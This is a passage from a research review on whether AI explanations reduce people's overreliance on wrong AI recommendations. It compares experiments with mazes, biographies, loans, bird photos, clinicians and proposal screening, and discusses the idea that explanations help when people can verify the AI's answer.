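| Easy (3) | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (8) | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (3) | 51% | 74% | 77% |

The evidence does not fully support the paper's subtitle, which states without qualification that explanations reduce overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. The difference between the last two columns was not significant in any band (p = .14, .21 and .59). When Zhang and colleagues analysed accuracy instead of agreement with the AI, the dependence on difficulty was not significant either (p = .12). Their model allowed for differences between people but not between biographies. The study also had only three biographies at each end of the scale so, like the 2021 experiment, it had too few wrong recommendations.

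The table also shows that much of the apparent overreliance on hard biographies was coincidence, since about half of the participants chose the same wrong answer as the AI before they saw the AI's answer. One of the three hard biographies describes a woman with a psychology degree and a doctorate in organisational behaviour who spent ten years as a professor at Harvard. The AI's answer was "professor", and the dataset's answer is "psychologist". Highlights probably couldn't help a reader here, because the words that support the wrong answer are true and relevant. In the easiest biography, by contrast, a woman with a degree in elementary education started her career at an elementary school, and most people who read the text can tell that the AI's answer, again "professor", is wrong.

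Some participants evidently did not read the easy biographies closely, because seeing the AI's recommendation raised wrong answers on them from 4% to 21%. This is consistent with the cost-benefit account, since reading a paragraph takes some effort and participants earned only a penny for each right answer. But the participants who filled in an exit survey did not report thinking about the AI's recommendation any more or less as decisions got harder, which suggests that if they were weighing effort against reward, they were not aware of it.

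The conflict with the maze studies largely disappears once we separate two meanings of "hard", as Zhang and colleagues do. A bigger maze takes more work, but anyone can reach its one clear answer with patience, whereas a hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one and patience won't settle it. In the mazes, the explanation became more useful as solving got harder because tracing a line still took fairly little effort. In the biographies, the highlights couldn't settle the question, so readers could check the AI only against their own judgement, which failed them on the hard cases. Zhang's thesis concludes more generally that people are especially prone to overrely on AI for challenging decisions, and that common feature-based explanations do not effectively prevent this.

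Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction based on a task's "assessability". They argue that an explanation is unlikely to increase trust when users can easily tell a correct output from an incorrect one, but may serve to justify whatever the system produced when they can't. If so, explanations should do harm on the hardest biographies. The three-point rise in the table is in the predicted direction but far too small to count as support.

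### Shortest paths and spelling

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong et al., 2025) provides the clearest support for the maze result from other tasks. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network in which each link has a length. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short passages. People saw an AI's suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

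Full explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions the most. Partial explanations, which de Jong and colleagues designed as a form of cognitive forcing (making people think before they accept an answer), helped less but were still better than no explanation. Both results contradict the 2021 claim, in two different tasks. People who scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, benefited more from the explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no link between this trait and the effect of explanations in hard mazes, though an exploratory analysis suggested one in medium mazes.

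As *AI Watchdog* describes these experiments, a full explanation amounted to showing the complete solution. The highlighted line in the mazes also showed the complete solution. People can check a solution like this, but it doesn't show how the AI reached its answer, which is what highlighted words and feature weights are meant to show.

### Fok and Weld on verifiability

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the 2021 experiment, turn this observation into a general theory in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify whether the AI's recommendation is correct. In their view, whether the explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning hardly matters for a single decision, so a made-up explanation that people can check is more useful than a faithful one they can't.

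Their analogy is to NP-complete problems in computer science, which may take exponentially long to solve but whose solutions are quick to check. One example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a network so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring can take impractically long, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each link in turn. Similarly, a path through a maze is easier to check, once highlighted, than to find.

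The format of an explanation does not determine whether it helps a reader check the AI's answer. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia entry that confirms it. A reader who trusts the encyclopedia can verify the answer by reading that sentence. In another example, a film reviewer praises the special effects and the theme but concludes that the film was terrible. The AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, so they reassure the reader even though the label is wrong.

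Fok and Weld call this kind of failure "plausible but wrong" and think it is common with feature-based explanations. In the opposite failure, the AI gives a correct answer for a wrong reason. A person who notices the wrong reason may reject the answer. Even someone who doesn't reject it still has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no work.

To support the theory, they sort 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether people with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. People with the AI did better than both in all five results with verifiable explanations, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, two of which came from the 2021 experiment, people did just as well without the explanation.

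A split this clean should raise some suspicion. Fok and Weld knew each study's result when they judged whether its explanation was verifiable, and they describe no independent way of judging this. They also say that verifiability is a matter of degree, which makes it easy to classify a study in whichever way suits their argument. Their standard for success is whether people working with the AI outperform both the AI and unaided people, which is different from whether explanations reduce overreliance. The maze paper, which they list among the five successes, did not test for this and instead compared explanations with recommendations alone.

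Predictions made in advance are a better test, and the paper contains a few. Fok and Weld expected that highlighting 90% of a maze's path would still help, because it leaves little to check. De Jong and colleagues' results for partial explanations loosely fit that prediction. Fok and Weld also imagined a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the *nearest* and an AI draws a path to its choice. They predicted that this would not help, because a person who sees one path still doesn't know whether the others are shorter. That prediction fits less well with De Jong and colleagues' first experiment, where participants also had to find shortest paths and full explanations reduced overreliance the most.

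The tasks and measures differ, so this is not a direct contradiction. But it points to a gap in the theory, which doesn't account for how much the work of proving an answer right can differ from the work of proving it wrong. A person can confirm that a path is the shortest only by ruling out every alternative, but needs just one shorter route to show that it isn't, and a drawn path makes it easy to look for shortcuts. Overreliance depends only on wrong recommendations, so an explanation can reduce it without letting anyone confirm a right one.

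A more exact test to apply to each task is therefore whether the explanation lets someone see a mistake without already knowing the answer.

| Task and explanation | Can people see a mistake without knowing the answer? | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, highlighted line | Yes, quickly | Clear reduction |
| Hard maze, written directions | Yes, but slowly | No detectable change |
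| Easy maze, highlighted line | Yes, but solving is as quick | No detectable change |
| Shortest path, full solution | Often, by finding a shortcut | Reduction |
| Text correction, full solution | Only with some knowledge of the language | Reduction |
| Easy biography, highlighted words | No, but most people know the answer | Possible reduction |
| Hard biography, highlighted words | No | No detectable change |

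The test separates the successes from the failures fairly well if it also accounts for the effort of checking. The written directions show why effort matters, since they are in principle as verifiable as the highlighted line but did not reduce overreliance.

Text correction and the easy biographies fit less well, because people drew on what they already knew. Text correction still mostly fits, since many people who would overlook a misspelling can judge a proposed correction once they see it, so the explanation saves them work. With the easy biographies, the highlights may only have prompted people to look at the text. If that benefit is real, it occurs where people least need an AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest it could still be useful when people supervise the automation of many simple decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation.

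### How far mazes resemble real decisions

Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes because they require no special knowledge and their difficulty and explanations can be varied separately. They compare the task to playing chess with a program that recommends a move and shows how the game might continue. They also acknowledge that little was at stake, that some participants enjoyed the puzzles, and that the explanations were perfect.

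The biggest difference from real use may be that the explanations were bad exactly when the answers were wrong, which is true of no real AI system. A line that runs through a wall shows only that this particular route fails. As Fok and Weld note, the exit might still be reachable another way, but that never happened in the experiments. A legal line always meant a right answer and a line through a wall always meant a wrong one, and people had ten practice mazes with feedback (five in the hard condition) to learn this.

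Faulty explanations can do harm even when the advice is correct. In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), an experiment with 160 people, incorrect explanations for correct advice lowered people's performance while they worked with the AI and left them with flawed ways of doing the task afterwards. Cabitza and colleagues (2024) paired correct advice with misleading explanations in logic puzzles, and report that the explanations swayed participants so much that they did not verify the advice. Logic puzzles are about as easy to check as any task, so people may not check an answer even when they can.

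Many of the decisions people want explainable AI for have no answer to check when the decision is made. Whether a borrower will default or a defendant will reoffend depends partly on things that have not happened yet. An explanation might reveal a gross error, such as a lung-cancer classifier basing its diagnosis on a mark outside the lung, but it can't let someone verify a loan prediction the way a highlighted path lets them verify the solution to a maze.

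Fok and Weld object to the usual definition of overreliance in such cases. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files and the AI makes the same recommendation for both, but one repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, a loan officer who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately once and overrelied once, although nobody could have told the two cases apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to outperform them. By that standard, someone who accepts an unchecked answer in a hard maze may be acting sensibly, as in the invented example where accepting gave the best return. The standard is reasonable for judging the person but less useful for judging an explanation, which is meant to supply the information the person lacks.

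The real-world tasks most like the maze are those where the AI can show a result that a person can inspect, such as a factual answer with the passage it came from. But Fok and Weld think most decisions cannot be easily verified, whatever form the explanation takes.

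## Kinds of explanation shown to lay participants

The highlighted line in the maze studies was a complete solution. An AI cannot offer one for a loan or bail decision, so designers instead describe the AI's calculation, show similar past cases, or show what would have changed the recommendation. Each type of explanation gives the reader something different to check.

### One loan application explained three ways

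Suppose an AI estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and recommends approval at 77% or above. One applicant asks for $12,000. The AI puts the chance at 74% and recommends rejection. (All the figures for this applicant are invented.)

A feature-based explanation divides the prediction among the details of the application. LIME, the method behind the highlights in the 2021 review tasks, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the AI's prediction for each, and fits a weighted sum that approximates the AI's predictions for applications close to this one. SHAP, another common method, uses a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The result might be that the average applicant has an 80% chance, and that this one loses 9 points for a low credit score and 4 for the size of the loan but gains 5 for income and 2 for a steady job. A reader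 would notice if the AI had counted something irrelevant, but would need to know already how much a credit score should matter to object to the 9 points.

An example-based explanation shows the most similar past applications. The usual method treats each application as a point in space, with a dimension for every detail, and picks the nearest points. The screen might show two earlier applicants, what the AI predicted for them, and whether they repaid. If the AI predicted that both would default but both repaid, even a participant who knows nothing about lending has a reason to doubt the AI. Without the outcomes, the participant can only judge whether the cases look alike.

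A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the recommendation, such as "if the loan had been $9,000, the AI would have recommended approval". *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) distinguishes counterfactuals, which explain a decision, from feature weights, which explain a predicted score. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) shows that a detail can have a large effect on the score without affecting the decision. In the loan example, income moves the score more than the size of the loan does, but without the 5 points for income the AI would still have recommended rejection. Without the 4-point penalty for the loan's size, the score would have been 78% and the AI would have recommended approval. The counterfactual therefore shows a reader that the case was close, but not whether the AI's cut-off is in the right place.

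### Experiments with loan applications

Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, gave 121 people 12 real loan applications from a peer-to-peer lending site. An AI made a recommendation on each application and was wrong on four. One group saw only the recommendations, a second also saw how much weight the AI gave each feature, and a third saw the profit or loss the AI expected from each option.

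| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 80% | 62.0% |
| Feature weights | 82% | 62.5% |
| Predicted profit or loss | 84% | 70.9% |

The first two figures for right recommendations are derived from the accuracy figures in the paper. The nine-point rise in overreliance with predicted outcomes was not significant (p = .14). It came mostly from cases where the AI forecast a loss, which fits the researchers' expectation that people would act to avoid losses. The forecast comes from the same model as the recommendation, so the two tend to be wrong together, even though a forecast loss looks like independent evidence for rejecting a loan.

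The feature weights in this experiment described the model as a whole and were the same for every applicant, so participants could not have used them to tell which of the 12 recommendations to doubt.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) tested four types of explanation with 288 people and eight loan requests. They compared examples, feature weights, if-then rules and counterfactuals with unexplained recommendations and with no AI. Counterfactuals improved accuracy and made people rely more on the AI when it was right, although participants found them less understandable. Feature weights did not improve accuracy. The increased reliance with counterfactuals could reflect a greater willingness to accept any advice, so it does not show that they help people catch mistakes.

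### How much people know about the task

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared explanations on two tasks that differ in how much ordinary people know about them. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot, 83% of participants said they knew more about the subject of the first task.

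Wang and Yin tested whether each of four types of explanation helped people understand an AI model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. The explanations showed the general importance of each feature, each feature's contribution to the particular prediction, similar cases, or counterfactuals. A control group saw no explanation. Each participant judged 32 cases twice, before and after seeing the AI's prediction.

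The effects differed greatly between the tasks. On the forest cover task, many of the explanations achieved none of the three aims. According to Cau and Spano's summary of the extended version of the study, feature contributions met more of the aims than the other types did when people had some knowledge of the subject. This fits the loan example, since a reader needs some idea of what should matter to spot a mistake from a list of weights.

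### Similar cases with and without their outcomes

Similar cases did much better in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), a small study with 26 participants. They had no special knowledge of the tasks, but 73% of them often used machine-learning tools or considered themselves experts in them. Half predicted incomes from census data, and half guessed people's professions from short biographies. They judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the AI's help while thinking aloud. For eight of the cases they saw LIME explanations, and for the other eight they saw the two most similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The AI was wrong on 6 of the 16.

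The paper's counts give these percentages of right answers:

| Task | AI's recommendation | Alone | With feature weights | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Right | 73% | 86% | 91% |
| Income | Wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Biographies | Right | 68% | 89% | 85% |
| Biographies | Wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |

When the AI was wrong, people shown feature weights did about half as well as they had alone. No group saw recommendations without explanations, so the wrong advice itself may have caused some of that drop. Both types of explanation came with the same kind of advice, however, so the comparison between them is fair.

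The advantage of examples came almost entirely from decisions where the AI was wrong and had also been wrong about both similar cases on the screen. These made up 23 of the 78 decisions where the AI was wrong and people saw examples, and participants got 20 of the 23 right. They got only 14 of the other 55 right (25%), hardly better than the 21% they managed with feature weights. The AI was never wrong about both similar cases when its recommendation was right, so in this experiment two past mistakes always meant a new one. They alerted participants to an error, as the line that turned blue beyond a wall did in the maze studies.

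The recordings suggest why feature weights did worse. Participants often deferred to the AI when they had no strong view of their own. In the biography task, participants shown highlights switched from a correct first answer to a wrong one ten times. In four of those cases, they disagreed with the highlights but accepted the recommendation anyway. One participant complained that highlights made them "think less". Yet 11 of the 26 participants preferred feature weights, and 7 of those 11 had performed better with examples.

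*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) found that showing people examples from the AI's training pictures increased overreliance. The 274 participants, about half of them psychology students, were asked to name the species of bird in 12 photographs with the help of reference pictures. They answered, saw the AI's suggestion, and answered again. The AI was right on seven photographs, about as many as people got right alone in pilots. Its suggestion came with no explanation, SHAP highlights on the photograph, the two most similar training pictures, or those two pictures with highlights.

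| | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 41.1% | 11.2% | 66.9% |
| Feature highlights | 33.1% | 16.3% | 65.5% |
| Examples | 49.0% | 20.7% | 65.4% |
| Examples with highlights | 50.4% | 27.3% | 63.4% |

When the AI was wrong, people in the two groups shown examples were more likely than the recommendation-only group to give up a right answer (pooled difference, 95% interval 1 to 25 percentage points). When the AI was right, they were also more likely than the group shown only highlights to accept a correction. This resembles the 2021 pattern, in which people accepted more of both good and bad advice. The analysis was exploratory, and the AI was wrong on only five photographs, which every participant saw.

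Chen and colleagues showed what the AI had predicted for each similar case and whether it had been right, whereas Casolin and colleagues removed the labels so that the examples would contain no more information than the highlights. For nearly all the photographs, both example pictures showed the species the AI had suggested. When the suggestion was wrong, people therefore usually saw two birds of the wrong species that looked like the one in the photograph. This makes the mistake more convincing without showing how accurate the AI has been.

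Wang and Yin's examples had a similar limitation, as Chen and colleagues point out. They came only from cases the AI had got right, so they could not reveal its weaknesses, and they did no better than feature-based explanations. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, an experiment on mushroom picking, found that showing people similar cases improved decisions more than heat maps or lists of concepts did. All three seemed especially effective when they gave people a reason to doubt the AI. These results suggest that examples help when they expose the AI's past mistakes. But the studies differ in many other ways, and a proper test would randomly assign people to see the same examples with or without outcomes.

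Later papers disagree about what Wang and Yin found on overreliance. Chen and colleagues list Wang and Yin's study among those in which feature-based explanations increased overreliance. Casolin and colleagues do too, but elsewhere in their paper they cite it as evidence that such explanations helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones. The study tested four types of explanation on two tasks and measured appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust separately. This allows 24 comparisons with its control group, so it is easy to find one that supports either reading.

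### Explanations with no information or false information

A placebo explanation has the form of a reason but no relevant content. If explanations increase acceptance merely by making an AI look competent, placebos should increase it too. Random highlights did so in Lai and Tan's experiment, and Jakubik and colleagues report that random examples in that experiment did too. In their own study, Jakubik and colleagues showed feature weights that were identical for every applicant and therefore close to a placebo. These weights left overreliance almost unchanged, but with about 40 people per group, the researchers could easily have missed a rise of ten points.

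Researchers can use false explanations to test whether people attend to the content at all. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer and colleagues asked people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Forty worked alone, 40 saw only the AI's answer, 40 saw it with a correct explanation, and 40 saw it with an incorrect one. GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The incorrect ones described features visible in the picture but attributed them to the wrong style.

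The AI's answer was always right, so the experiment could not measure overreliance, and participants working with the AI could lose accuracy only by rejecting right answers. The drop in accuracy mentioned earlier therefore shows that at least some participants read the false explanations and let the content affect their decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people take any explanation as a sign of the AI's competence, regardless of its content. The lasting harm appeared in a final test, where participants classified six new buildings without the AI.

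### Opposing effects of trust and scrutiny

An explanation might prompt scrutiny and build trust at the same time. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, both before and after showing them an AI's recommendation. About half also saw SHAP explanations. The AI was 98% accurate in tests, so the researchers distorted some of its input data to make it wrong half the time.

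After the 12 cars, participants rated how transparent the AI was, how competent it was, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. The researchers then fitted a statistical model linking these ratings to harmful switches, in which someone gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. In the model, explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and perceived transparency affected harmful switches by three paths:

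| Path from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = +0.211 |
| Through giving the AI responsibility | 0.664 × 0.327 = +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer harmful switches. But people who found the AI more transparent also trusted it more and gave it more of the responsibility, and both were associated with more harmful switches. If the direct effect had been −0.428, the total effect would have been zero. A comparison between people with and without explanations would then have found no difference, even though explanations were preventing some mistakes and causing others. Null results elsewhere in this literature could be due to similar offsetting effects.

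That possibility is difficult to test with a model like this, because the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not whether people trusted the AI or held it responsible. People who had followed the AI may have rated it as competent afterwards to justify doing so, in which case the switches influenced the ratings. Some people may also rate any system highly and follow it readily.

The evidence for the protective path is especially weak. Before adjustment, people who rated the AI as more transparent made slightly more harmful switches (correlation of 0.139). The relationship becomes negative only when the model holds trust and responsibility constant, and even then it is barely significant (p = .045). Transparency and trust ratings were so closely correlated (0.774) that estimates of their separate effects depend heavily on the model being correct.

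The randomised comparison is simpler and more reliable. Calculated from the paper's correlations and standard deviations, the average number of harmful switches per person was about 1.14 with explanations and 0.85 without. Helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, averaged about 0.64 and 0.56. Both differences are in the direction of the 2021 claim, but neither is significant. Explanations did not significantly raise trust or the AI's perceived responsibility either. A stronger test of the responsibility path would be to tell a random subset of participants that they must justify their decisions.

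### Discrimination across tasks

No type of explanation reliably improved discrimination across these tasks. The table shows d′, the signal detection measure introduced earlier, for the experiments with a recommendation-only baseline and enough published figures to calculate it, including Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment. The loan figures use all accepted recommendations, while the others use only cases where people could switch, so d′ is comparable within a row but not between tasks.

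| Task | Explanation | d′, recommendation only | d′, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Highlighted words | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Loans | General feature weights | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Loans | Predicted profit or loss | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Birds | Feature highlights | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Birds | Examples without labels | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Birds | Examples with highlights | 0.99 | 0.61 |

These are rough estimates from group averages, and none of the studies tested differences in d′. Feature-based explanations appear to help slightly in two tasks and hurt in the third. Examples without labels appear to hurt in the only task that used them.

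The table leaves out the most promising type of explanation, examples that include outcomes, because Chen and colleagues had no recommendation-only group. In their income task, d′ was 1.03 with these examples and 0.17 with feature weights. That difference is far larger than any in the table, but it comes from 13 people.

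## Experiments with clinicians and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far had no special knowledge of the subject. But a radiologist knows enough to doubt a diagnosis when the AI has highlighted the wrong part of a lung, so professionals should be best able to use an explanation to catch a mistake.

Summaries of this research often merge three different results. Explanations may not help professionals reject bad advice, leaving the overreliance rate W unchanged. They may raise W by making bad advice more persuasive, which is the 2021 claim. Or they may raise R by convincing professionals to accept correct advice.

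Studies of professionals most consistently find that explanations don't help them reject bad AI advice. Some studies also found that explanations made bad advice more persuasive, most clearly when a language model wrote the explanations, but others that could have detected this effect did not. Explanations sometimes led professionals to accept more good advice too, though in most studies this didn't make them more accurate overall.

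### Failing to rescue clinicians from bad advice

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 invented cases, each with an AI recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted 84% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, even though they reported less trust in the wrong ones and learned after every case whether the AI had been right. Because everyone saw the same kind of advice, the experiment can't show whether explanations affect overreliance.

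In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) showed 220 clinicians descriptions of patients who needed an antidepressant. Some descriptions came with a recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. Clinicians did not match the choices of expert psychopharmacologists significantly more often with recommendations than without them. Some recommendations were deliberately poor, and explanations did not protect clinicians from these, according to a summary by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The bioethicist Melissa McCradden (2021) responded in *When is accuracy off-target?* that explainability may not fulfill the role that some ethics guidelines give it.

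*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) summarises an experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023, in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not let clinicians see through the bias, but the figure combines the effects of the bad advice and the explanations, so it is not evidence that the explanations made things worse.

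### Prescribing in intensive care

Nagendran and colleagues tested AI advice both with and without explanations. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw 16 of 24 cases. Some cases came with no advice, some with doses that other doctors had chosen, some with an AI's suggested doses, and some with the AI's doses plus a list of the factors that most influenced them.

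The AI's suggestions shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one. The shift in vasopressor doses was the same either way. Nobody knows the right dose for such patients, so the experiment could not count wrong recommendations or measure overreliance. The result is still relevant to the 2021 claim. If an explanation made people more willing to accept any advice, doses should have shifted further when the doctors saw one.

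One possible reason the explanations didn't move the doctors further is that the suggestion alone had already moved them as far as they were willing to go. Another may be that the listed factors seemed physiologically implausible, as several doctors commented. Lay participants could not have made this kind of objection. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful followed the explained advice no more closely than those who rated them as useless.

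In the follow-up *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues put 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and an experimenter playing the nurse. The physicians chose doses, saw a safe or an unsafe recommendation with four explanations beside it, and could then change the doses. Glasses with built-in cameras recorded where they looked.

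Physicians looked at the AI screen more when its recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 in safe scenarios. The team concluded that the explanations themselves got no appreciable extra attention in unsafe scenarios, and so did not appear to protect physicians from unsafe recommendations. But average fixations per explanation were a quarter higher in unsafe scenarios (94 compared with 75), and the team calculated afterwards that 19 physicians were too few to detect a difference reliably.

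Physicians' final vasopressor doses were much further from the unsafe recommendations than from the safe ones, but their final fluid doses were about equally far from both. All the physicians saw explanations, so we can't tell whether they would have noticed the unsafe doses just as often without explanations.

### What clinical comparisons have found

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen tested whether explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

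In three of the studies in that tally, explained advice did more harm than unexplained advice when the AI was wrong, because clinicians accepted more of its mistakes. Two of these are among the five studies where performance improved overall, and the third is among the six with no overall effect. This is the pattern described earlier, in which accuracy rises or stays level while overreliance grows. It may be more common than the tally shows, because Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that reported agreement with wrong advice as a measure of overreliance.

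In two studies in the review, however, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained wrong advice, which suggests that they noticed a problem. Explanations of the individual case ("local" explanations) also worked better than descriptions of the model as a whole ("global" ones), improving performance in one study and increasing agreement with the AI in another, though more agreement helps only when the AI is right.

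Several other clinical studies are hard to use because they report only accuracy or trust, or tested only correct advice:

- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw highlights on the scan. The last step was not significant, and amounts to one extra correct reading for every five neurosurgeons.
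- *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the AI.
- *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so greater compliance of any kind would have looked like an improvement.

### Physicians and the public diagnosing skin conditions

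*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026) is the most direct comparison of professionals with the public. In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether moles were cancerous. Each saw 12 photographs from a pool of 82, and the AI was wrong on 2 of the 12. The recommendation-only group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others also saw a heat map, similar photographs, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows how much the AI's help changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

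| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Because there were only two possible answers, a larger loss in the last column means more overreliance. All three kinds of explanation moved people in the direction Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021, and the extra harm from written explanations was statistically significant (p = .035). The similar photographs always had the same label as the AI's prediction, so people could not use them to spot its mistakes, as with the unlabelled bird pictures discussed earlier.

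Written explanations still gave lay people the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was right on 10 of the 12 photographs. Based on the figures in the table, that advantage would disappear if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They looked at photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each, choosing from hundreds of diseases. The AI was wrong on two or three of the 12 cases. Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them.

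This result may overstate how well the physicians resisted wrong advice. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would have relied on bad advice without becoming less accurate.

A rough calculation shows that the experiment could detect so little that physicians who could not tell good advice from bad would have looked almost as resilient as the ones in the paper. The AI's help raised first-choice accuracy by 21.5 points. If that gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right, physicians switched from a wrong answer to its right one about three times in ten. If they had been equally willing to switch to wrong advice, they would have lost three tenths of the 11.5% they got right alone, or about 3.5 points. Each of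 the four groups made about 95 decisions on wrong advice, so the loss would have been about three decisions per group.

Xu and colleagues had a better comparison in 320 medical students who did the same task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The team also counted "deferential" participants, who got cases right only when the AI did, and found more of them among the students (p = .037). But this measure can't separate deference from ignorance, because someone who ignored the AI and didn't know the answer to the two or three cases where it was wrong would also count as deferential.

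The physicians' apparent resistance also depended on whether they saw the AI's advice before or after making their own diagnosis. In the written-explanation group, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the advice first.

Explanations did not clearly help or harm the physicians' overall accuracy. It rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .27). Zewe describes this result in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* as clinicians doing best without explanations. Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations than without AI.

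### Screening proposals for an innovation challenge

Written explanations had a clearer effect on people who screen proposals. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with MIT Solve, an organisation that funds projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 evaluators decided which of 48 real entries to a global health challenge should advance to the next round. Some worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

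Evaluators who received AI advice, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those who received none. Rationales made no difference when the AI recommended a pass, or when it recommended failure on objective grounds, which evaluators could check against the application. When it recommended failure on subjective grounds, evaluators who saw a rationale followed the advice 12 percentage points more often. Fok and Weld's theory of verifiability would predict this, because a persuasive argument has the most influence when people can't check the answer.

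People who follow more advice do not necessarily accept more wrong advice. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a 2025 abstract on the experiment, reports that rationales increased compliance but did not improve decisions compared with unexplained advice. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a stronger finding from the newest version of the paper. Unexplained recommendations brought evaluators closer to the judgement of an expert panel, while explained ones did not. With rationales, evaluators rejected substantially more entries that the panel would have advanced, and they overrode fewer of the AI's mistakes.

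On this account, the experiment supports the 2021 claim for recommendations to reject, but the effect does not seem to extend to all advice. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post about the same paper, reports roughly 75% agreement with the AI for both explained and unexplained recommendations, against 54% among evaluators who never saw them. A "wrong" recommendation is also less clear-cut here than a wrong diagnosis, because it is judged against a panel's opinion on a matter where experts can reasonably differ.

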